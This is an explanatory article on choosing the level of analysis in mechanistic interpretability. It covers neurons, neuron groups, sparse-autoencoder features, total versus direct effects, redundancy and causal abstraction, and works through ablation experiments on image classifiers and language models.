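# Single neurons, neuron groups, sparse-autoencoder features and direct effects: choosing the level of analysis in mechanistic interpretability

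## The units of a language model and the ways to measure their effects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In one standard experiment, similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, researchers remove or overwrite part of a network, run it again and compare the two outputs. They have to choose how large a part to alter, which is called the level of analysis, or grain, of the experiment. The part may be one neuron, a group of neurons, or a "feature" that a second network has learned to pick out. They also have to choose whether to let the change affect the rest of the network or to hold the rest fixed while they measure the result.

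Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model scores "are" higher than "is" after "The parents". She switches off the several thousand neurons in one layer one at a time, restoring each before switching off the next. Each time, "are" still scores higher by about the same margin. She concludes that the layer does not matter for verb agreement.

That does not follow, because every run left all but one of the layer's neurons working, so she has never seen the model without the layer. If a thousand neurons each supply a thousandth of the preference, every run gives a null result (an effect she cannot tell from zero), even though together they supply all of it. Or the layer may represent "plural subject" as a pattern of activity across many neurons, with too little of it in any one neuron to notice. She also measured the effect at the model's output, after later layers could have compensated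 for the missing neuron. Her data are compatible with all of these possibilities, and also with the layer being irrelevant.

### What a transformer adds up

Large language models are, for the most part, transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and a layer changes it only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block works on each position separately. If $r_i$ is the residual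 stream after layer $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the outputs of the two blocks, then

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

A unit "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix. The vector that the unit adds back is its write.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers usually measure the outcome of an ablation experiment as a logit difference, here the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

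Because the residual stream is a sum, an early unit can affect the answer in two ways. Its output can stay in the sum and reach the unembedding unchanged, or later units can read that output and change what they add to the stream.

### Two things that researchers call a neuron

Inside an MLP block, a matrix expands the input into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the list back to the width of the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two expanded lists entry by entry after passing one of them through the nonlinearity. Either way the result before the down-projection is a list of hidden activations $h$, and a neuron in the strict sense is one entry $h_k$ of that list. The block's output is then

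$$m = \sum_k h_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is a fixed vector, the column of the down-projection that belongs to neuron $k$. So the neuron's write always points along the same line, and only its size and sign vary with the input.

Some researchers have also intervened on entries of the output $m$, or of the residual stream, and called those entries neurons. But each entry of $m$ mixes small contributions from every neuron in the block. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged basis, one whose individual coordinates are made special by something in the architecture. Hidden activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. In theory the residual stream has none, because one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model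 with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. In an arbitrary basis of $d$ coordinates, a feature puts only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each coordinate, or about 1/64 for a stream 4,096 wide.

In practice, some residual coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values. They then trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers. The outliers vanished from the stream and the models performed just as well, so models do not need extreme values in individual residual coordinates. The paper provisionally attributes the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

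The result depends heavily on which list a researcher picks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to subject-verb agreement. They kept the top units, replaced the others with their averages, and counted how many they had to keep to restore the model's preference for the right verb. They needed about a hundred times fewer hidden activations than MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the output coordinates as the baseline, so a conclusion from that work that "neurons" make a poor unit may apply to those coordinates rather than to neurons.

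### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Even neurons in the strict sense can be hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and switching it off disrupts how the model processes all of them.

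The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being Korean, though there is no agreed definition. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, it stored extra ones, along directions no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because an active feature also looks like faint activity in features with overlapping directions. But rare features are seldom active together,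 and a nonlinearity can filter out the faint activity, so the benefit of storing more features can outweigh the interference.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation of it. Features could be orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons, in which case a rotation would align them. Bricken and colleagues give another example of polysemanticity without superposition. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty in one case out of four and must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both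 A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. No choice of direction can then separate A from B, because the neuron's activation is the same for both.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do lie along overlapping directions, finding them takes a method that can return more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $x$, its encoder computes

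$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the result:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, which keeps most of them at zero for any one input. An SAE feature is one direction $d_i$ together with its activation $f_i$ on a given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples from an MLP block with 512 neurons, and studied a set of 4,096 features most closely.

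The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never exactly matches $x$, and the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is not small. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that calls SAE features "latents", collects measurements of its effect. Replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the SAE had been trained on data from the task and by 40% when it had been trained on the full range of text. Removing features cannot reveal what the network does with information in the error. The careful way to remove a feature is therefore to subtract $f_i d_i$ from $x$, which keeps the error in place, rather than to replace $x$ with a reconstruction that lacks that term.

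A sweep over neurons can miss features like one in the 4,096 set that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 on 27 different neurons, and the single neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues call the feature "effectively invisible" to anyone looking at neurons. They base this on what the neurons respond to and which tokens they promote, in a one-layer model, for a feature they picked because it was easy to analyse. The example is good evidence that such features exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

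Ablating those 27 neurons as a group would also differ from removing the feature. A neuron group is a set of neurons that the researcher removes or overwrites together, which also removes any other information they carry. Subtracting the feature changes many neurons slightly and leaves their other information in place. Theory does not settle which of these units is right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that any way of dividing up a network is a hypothesis that experiments can prove wrong.

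### What to put in the unit's place

"Removing" a unit really means giving its activation a different value, because the computation downstream needs some number there. The common choices are:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It is the simplest option, but zero may be a value that the unit rarely takes, and then the later layers receive inputs unlike any they met in training.
- **Mean ablation** uses the unit's average over a dataset. This takes away only what varies from input to input, so a neuron with a large but constant activation will show no effect.
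- **Resample ablation** uses the unit's value on some other input. Each value is one that the network really produces, at the cost of noise. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts and still saw large differences from one replacement to the next.

Patching also overwrites a unit with its value on a second input, but the researcher chooses that input to isolate one difference. "The parents" and "The parent" differ only in the number of the noun, so patching a unit from one run into the other tests whether the unit carries number. Geiger and colleagues reserve "activation patching" for this operation and note that other researchers also use the term for ablations. The narrow sense is more useful because a null result always depends on the value that was inserted. For example, zeroing a unit may have a large effect even when patching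 it has no effect on number.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Picture three dots. X, on the left, is the unit under study. Y, on the right, is the output, say a logit difference. M, between them, stands for everything that comes after X and before the output. One arrow runs from X straight to Y, another from X to M, and a third from M to Y. The straight arrow is X's own write, travelling down the residual stream untouched. McGrath and colleagues define three effects, which on this diagram come to the following:

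- **Total effect:** give X its new value, let M recompute, and record the change in Y.
- **Direct effect:** give X its new value, hold M at the value it had in the original run, and record the change in Y.
- **Indirect effect:** keep X at its original value, give M the value it takes when X is altered, and record the change in Y.

A toy model from the same paper illustrates the difference. In this model, Y = X + M, and X is 3 in the original run. M is 0 when X has its original value and 3 otherwise, so Y is originally 3. Setting X to 0 raises M to 3, which leaves Y at 3, so the total effect is 0. If M is held at 0 when X is set to 0, Y falls to 0, a direct effect of −3. If X is kept at 3 and M is set to 3, Y rises to 6, an indirect effect of +3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because Y is a plain sum. In a real transformer, this is only approximately true because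 of the rescaling before the unembedding.

A researcher who measures total effects will report that X does nothing, while one who measures direct effects will report that X supplies the entire answer. These findings are compatible because the total effect measures whether the model would still give this answer without X, and the direct effect measures what X itself contributed to the output on this run. Real models show a partial version of the toy model's behaviour, known as self-repair.

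The same number can be called an "indirect effect" in one paper and a "total effect" in another. In causal mediation analysis, which Geiger and colleagues also set out, the model's input changes, and the "indirect effect" is the part of the input's influence that passes through the neuron. Researchers measure it by patching the neuron and letting everything after it respond. Apart from the sign, this is the total effect of patching that neuron as defined above.

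The diagram applies whether X is a neuron, a group of neurons, an SAE feature, an attention head or a whole layer. McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects for entire attention and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues estimated both effects between pairs of single neurons, with the later neuron as Y. They let gradients flow through the MLP blocks in between to get the total effect, and blocked them there to get the direct effect. A direct effect is a way of measuring what a unit does, so it isn't an alternative to studying neurons, neuron groups or features.

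The researcher studying the verb-agreement layer altered single neurons and measured their total effects. She can change the unit and the type of effect independently. Because her claim was about the layer, the obvious next step is to ablate the whole layer and measure the final output again, which takes one run per prompt instead of several thousand. If that also shows no effect, she can repeat the ablation while holding the later layers at their original values, to test whether they had been compensating for it.

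## Why a null result for single units does not carry over to groups or features

Suppose the researcher ablates the whole layer and the preference for "are" disappears, although no single neuron made any difference. Both results can be right, for several reasons. The reason matters because running more prompts would fix some single-neuron sweeps but not others. In the toy cases below, a unit's effect means its total effect with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that removing the unit lowers the output.

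### Many small effects

Suppose 400 neurons each add 0.01 to the logit difference. The researcher estimates each neuron's effect from a sample of prompts, and sampling noise typically shifts an estimate by about 0.02 (its standard error). Each true effect is half that size, so she can't tell it from zero. Together the neurons add 4 logits, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 55. If she ablates all 400 at once, she will see the effect even with ten times as much noise.

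The sweep does contain weak evidence of the effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of the 400 neurons would look significant, compared with 20 by chance. Almost none remain significant once she corrects for running 400 tests. She could instead add up all 400 estimates. If their errors are independent, the total is about 4 with a standard error of 0.4, which is a clear result. But she has probably used the same prompts for every neuron, so the errors may be correlated, and at worst the standard error of the total is 8.

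*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that people fall back on single neurons because high-dimensional systems are hard to picture. It gives the bell curve as an example. In one dimension most of its mass lies near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell away from the centre. With 100 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, although most of its individual coordinates are within 1 of zero.

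### Redundant units

Now let the output be y = max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. Each input's individual effect here is exactly zero, so testing more prompts will not reveal one.

Ordinary neurons can compute this function. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three of them, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose output is half their sum. When both inputs are 1, the neurons hold 0, 0 and 2, and the output is 1. If x₁ drops to 0, the third neuron falls from 2 to 1, but the second rises from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1.

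In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the ways units combine into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Removing one input at a time from a normal run finds the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses those to OR gates. Restoring one input at a time finds the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses those to AND gates. In the max example, setting x₁ back to 1 when both inputs are at 0 raises y from 0 to 1. Working in both directions takes about twice as many runs, which is still far fewer than trying every combination would take.

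Removing a component from a trained model and restoring it can give very different estimates of its effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, on prompts that mention two names and then repeat one of them. The model should predict the other name. When they removed one head by replacing its value with the one from a prompt with no repeated name, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 0.29. When they ran the model on that other prompt and restored only this head, the logit difference rose by 2.58. The head ranks first of 144 when heads are measured by restoring them and twelfth when they are measured by removing them.

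There is some theoretical reason to expect that other components can compensate when a researcher ablates one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that training on data with a hierarchical structure tends to spread predictive power over several components, which makes this compensation possible. It is unclear how closely real text meets the proof's assumptions.

### A feature spread over many neurons

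Suppose a feature's direction has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, and each neuron has an activation of 1. The projection onto the feature, which measures how strongly it is present, is 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10. Zeroing one neuron lowers the projection to 9.9, a loss of 1%. If a later unit responds only to whether the projection exceeds 5, this loss has no effect on its output.

This is harder to detect than the max example, where testing pairs would uncover the two redundant units. Here the researcher can zero any 49 neurons and still leave the projection at 5.1, so she sees no effect until she removes a fiftieth. Restoring neurons one at a time doesn't help either, because each contributes only 0.1 and the threshold is 5. She has to intervene on a large group or on the feature.

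Those two interventions have the same effect in this example. Removing the feature means subtracting 10 times its direction, which lowers every neuron from 1 to 0. But real neurons usually carry other information too. If a second feature is also active with a strength of 6, and has weights of +0.1 on half the neurons and −0.1 on the rest, then half the neurons are at 1.6 and half are at 0.4. The original feature still has a projection of 10. Subtracting it leaves the neurons at 0.6 and −0.6, with the second feature intact. Zeroing all 100 neurons destroys both features, and zeroing one of the neurons at 1.6 reduces the projection onto each feature by 0.16.

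Ablating a feature alters all its neurons at once without necessarily zeroing any of them, while ablating a neuron removes a little of every feature that has weight on it. No set of zeroed neurons reproduces the removal of the original feature, and a null result from either test doesn't carry over to the other. For example, if the output depends only on the added feature, ablating the original one changes nothing, but ablating the neurons it uses changes the output a lot. Subtracting a feature also has side effects, because it can leave a ReLU neuron at a value like −0.6, which the neuron never produces.

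### Effects that cancel

A null result for a group does not show that its members have no effect. If removing unit A lowers the output by 2 and removing unit B raises it by 2, removing both may change nothing. Ablating the whole layer could therefore have no net effect on verb agreement even though some of its neurons have large individual effects.

Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the model's preference for the right answer. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed two such heads one at a time, the logit difference rose by 1.25 and 0.83. Removing the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for this task (the set of units that carries it out) lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

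Fixed effects of opposite sign don't fully explain this, because the contribution of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is present. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit in place but raised it by 1.08 with the circuit gone.

### What follows if effects add up

Some inference from single units to groups is valid. Write $e_i$ for the effect of removing unit $i$ alone and $E_C$ for the effect of removing the whole group $C$. If effects are additive, then

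$$E_C = \sum_{i \in C} e_i \quad\text{and so}\quad |E_C| \le \sum_{i \in C} |e_i|$$

A researcher who has shown that every single effect is small can add up her bounds to get a bound on the group, but each one has to be very tight for the total to be useful. An estimate of 0.01 logits with a standard error of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.05, so she can rule out effects above about 0.05. For 400 neurons, that gives a bound of 20 logits, which is too loose to rule out anything of interest. To show that the group's effect is less than half a logit, she would have to bound each neuron's effect at 0.00125, which takes roughly a thousand times as many prompts, so it's much easier to ablate the group.

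Without additivity, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the group's effect contains further terms:

$$E_C = \sum_{i \in C} e_i + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I_T$$

Here $I_T$ is the interaction among the units in the subset $T$. For two units, it is the joint effect minus the two single effects, so in the max example it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which is the whole effect. A group of 12 units has 4,083 interaction terms, and a group of 400 has 79,800 pairwise terms alone. With the threshold at 5, every interaction among fewer than 50 neurons is zero, so a researcher who checked all the pairs and triples would wrongly conclude that the effects are additive.

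Interactions come from bends in the computation that follows. The paper proves this for a unit and the routes around it, and the same reasoning applies to two neurons in one layer, because their writes simply add in the residual stream. If removing them shifts the stream by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, and the output $Y$ is a smooth function of the stream, then

$$|I_{AB}| \le \|\delta_A\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 Y\|$$

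where the last factor is the greatest curvature of $Y$ over the region that the two removals cover. Additivity is exact when the later computation is linear there, and close when the changes are small. It fails when a large change crosses a threshold or a unit saturates. Direct effects are much safer in this respect, since holding the later layers fixed takes away every bend except the final rescaling. But adding them up bounds only the direct part of the group's effect.

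Comparing the effects of removing a unit and restoring it gives a rough check on how much the unit interacts with the rest of the model, because the two agree when there are no interactions. In GPT-2 small, the two methods' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differed in one word. For the task with two names, the correlation was 0.51 in the same model and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Patching "parent" into "parents" is therefore a fairly safe case, at least for attention heads, though zeroing a unit may change its activation much more than patching does.

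Results on artificial test models can be misleading here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from short programs. A method that does well on such models has not been tested on redundancy. Redundancy also occurs among learned features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes an earlier test of 20 pairs of related SAE features in a model of gene activity in single cells. In every pair, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the two individual effects.

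### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have argued about such cases for decades. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. An ablation experiment applies more or less this test. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the standard counterexamples to the test therefore also apply to interpretability research.

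In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw or without Billy's, so by Lewis's test neither throw made a difference. The max example is an arithmetic version of this case. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller counts compensation by later layers as preemption, which fits the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, where M makes up for the loss of X.

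Mueller expects an ablation search to find Suzy's throw and miss Billy's, which is the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss when Suzy's throw is removed. If it makes up for all of the loss, removing Suzy's throw also has zero total effect.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation handles preemption better. On this account, as described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. If Billy's contribution stays at zero, the bottle survives when Suzy's throw is removed. In a network, this means measuring a direct effect. Removing Suzy's throw doesn't help when both throw at once, because Billy's rock still hits if his throw is held fixed. But the definition is met if *any* intervention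 on X changes Y, not just removal. In the max example, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output to 2. Mueller similarly recommends injecting high activations into inactive units as well as ablating active ones.

A researcher can also look for a preempted backup by removing the cause she has found and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search in four models, after removing the connections that carried information about whether something is animate. The search found almost nothing. The paper concludes that there is no strong, compact backup, but that a backup might be spread across a much larger set of connections. This caution is justified, because a search for compact circuits could easily miss a backup as diffuse as the feature spread over 100 neurons.

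Lewis tried to deal with preemption by saying that C causes E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. But dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the projection of the spread-out feature depends on each neuron, and the output depends on the projection, but the output doesn't depend on any one neuron.

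Mueller reports a condition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantees dependence passes from a cause to an outcome through a middle variable. The cause must be able to set the middle variable to any of its possible values, and every path from the cause to the outcome must run through that variable. One neuron in a hundred can't move the projection through its whole range, but the full group can.

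A neural network's output varies continuously, unlike whether a bottle breaks, so a cause that makes a small difference still makes a difference. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the units whose effects exceed some cutoff, which treats small effects as if they were zero. The omissions may also be biased, because a model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes contribute to the same effect in a network, their contributions will often just add up.

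Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, comes close to supplying an example. He overwrote groups of 12 neurons to make small language models give the wrong answer to a two-step question, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" for a riddle about *The Lion King*. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. The wrong answer produced by overwriting all 12 neurons therefore has more than one sufficient cause. But the neurons' effects on the margin between the answers were roughly additive, so the overdetermination appears only when researchers measure which answer the model prefers. This supports the objection about continuity, but it also supports Mueller's reply, since researchers often report which answer the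 model prefers.

### When a coarse variable is a fair summary

This does not make a group or a feature the right unit by default. A researcher can choose any 100 neurons and name them as a group. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test whether the name describes a causal role the group plays in the model.

The researcher first writes down a simple model H of what the network L is doing, along with a rule τ that translates states of the network into values of H's variables. Another rule, ω, pairs interventions on the network with interventions on H. Then H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention $I$ that the rules cover,

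$$\tau(\text{result of } I \text{ in } L) = \text{result of } \omega(I) \text{ in } H$$

She should get the same answer whether she intervenes on the network and then summarises it, or summarises it and then intervenes on the summary.

The projection of the 100 neurons can serve as the coarse variable. Zeroing neurons 1 to 10 lowers it to 9, and so does zeroing neurons 11 to 20 or scaling every neuron down to 0.9. If the projection is a fair summary, all three interventions must have the same effect on the output. If zeroing neurons 1 to 10 has a larger effect than the other two interventions, the projection leaves out something that affects the output.

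The summary can be even coarser, recording only whether the projection exceeds a threshold. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but it would be misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. The cause should be proportional to the effect. With a threshold at 5, the proportional cause is that the projection exceeds 5, and its exact value matters no more than the shade of red. On this hypothesis, removing one neuron should have no effect, so the null result that seemed to count against the neurons is expected.

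Features need an extra step because they share neurons, and earlier versions of the theory assigned each coarse variable a separate set of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees. When both bits are 1, the neurons' values are about 1.28 and 0.60. Switching off one bit changes them to 0.34 and 0.94, so both neurons must change, in opposite directions. Zeroing the neuron at 1.28 corresponds to b​its of −0.20 and 0.56, which no input produces. The extended theory permits interventions along the tilted axes, so each bit can be tested fairly.

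In practice the match is rarely perfect, and researchers report the share of patches for which the network's output agrees with the coarse model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show that this average can be misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% agreement. They then sorted the inputs by which pairs they could swap successfully and found two kinds, which differed in whether "A and B" was true. When it was false, the answer was just C, so a variable that tracked only C could be mistaken for the answer. Swaps usually worked between inputs of the same kind and usually failed across kinds, so the coarse variable had merged two things that the network keeps separate.

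## Experiments that remove one neuron or one attention head

Much of the early evidence on single units comes from convolutional networks that classify images. A unit in such a network is usually a feature map, the grid of activations produced by sliding one filter across the image. Removing the unit means setting the whole grid to zero. These experiments measure total effects, and many found almost no effect, though for different reasons.

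### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones that a network needs most. They scored each unit for class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

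Morcos and colleagues then zeroed units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did little harm. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and said the result might not hold for simpler features.

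Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned the true ones. Some of the memorising networks had been trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units passed the dropout fraction, then deteriorated quickly. The researchers suggest that such a network makes just enough copies of its information to survive dropout. Removing any single unit from these networks would have had almost no effect, even though they depended heavily on the units as a set.

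The choice of outcome measure can also produce a null result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and small gains on other classes can offset even that. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

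Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest loss on any one class quite well. Because the largest of 365 noisy differences will usually be above zero by chance, they built a baseline by rotating the layer's activations at random and removing one rotated coordinate at a time. The worst losses were smaller than with real units. When they retrained the network with dropout in this layer, the worst losses from removing its units shrank sharply, while overall accuracy was only 2% lower. The importance of a single unit therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, not just on the task.

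*TinyEmo* (2024) describes a model that classifies the emotion in images. The 50 images that most strongly activated one of its neurons were all images of sadness. Overall accuracy held up when the researchers switched off neurons one at a time, and they concluded that other neurons compensate. Overall accuracy alone can't establish this, because the neuron may not have mattered in the first place, or switching it off may have lowered accuracy on one emotion with little effect on the average.

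### Whether a network needs selective units at all

Removing a unit from a finished network shows whether that network relies on it. It can't show whether the network had to develop such a unit in the first place, because the rest of the network learned its weights with the unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of the units:

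$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity, and a negative $\alpha$ penalizes it. In an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, a penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in the 18-layer network at every strength tested.

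A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combination and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some of the selectivity in those two layers may therefore have moved into combinations.

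These results are compatible with the bed unit result, because one network can depend on a selective unit that a differently trained network would not need. Leavitt and Morcos also mention a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units but some benefit when they removed many.

Leavitt and Morcos propose a test in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If single curve-detecting neurons matter, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that neuron is for curves. If the network relies on combinations of neurons, zeroing a curve direction that spans many neurons should do more damage than removing any one of them.

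### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model on more than 80 million Amazon reviews. The model was an LSTM, which reads text in sequence and updates a hidden state as it goes. One neuron in that state strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden state. A classifier using every neuron judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 91.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.9% without the sentiment neuron and 88.5% with only that neuron. On three other sets of reviews, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these were more accurate than the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron.

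But they deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and then trained a new classifier, so the language model ran intact. Their result shows that information about sentiment was available elsewhere in the hidden state, but not whether the model used the neuron to predict the next character. All four datasets also consist of reviews, and OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the model performs worse as text diverges from reviews.

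Keeping the classifier fixed can give the opposite result. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes removing a single direction that tracks positive and negative emotion in three language models. A sentiment classifier trained on the unaltered activations then performed worse, while removing random directions of matched size did not have this effect. This shows that the classifier relied on the direction, but a retrained classifier might have found the same information elsewhere. Neither experiment measured the language model's own predictions after the removal.

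### An audit of attention heads in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, sets three conditions for a single-head ablation, whether its result is null or positive. The code has to remove the intended unit, the outcome measure must be able to change in response, and the effect has to be larger than the effects of matched controls on data not used to choose the unit.

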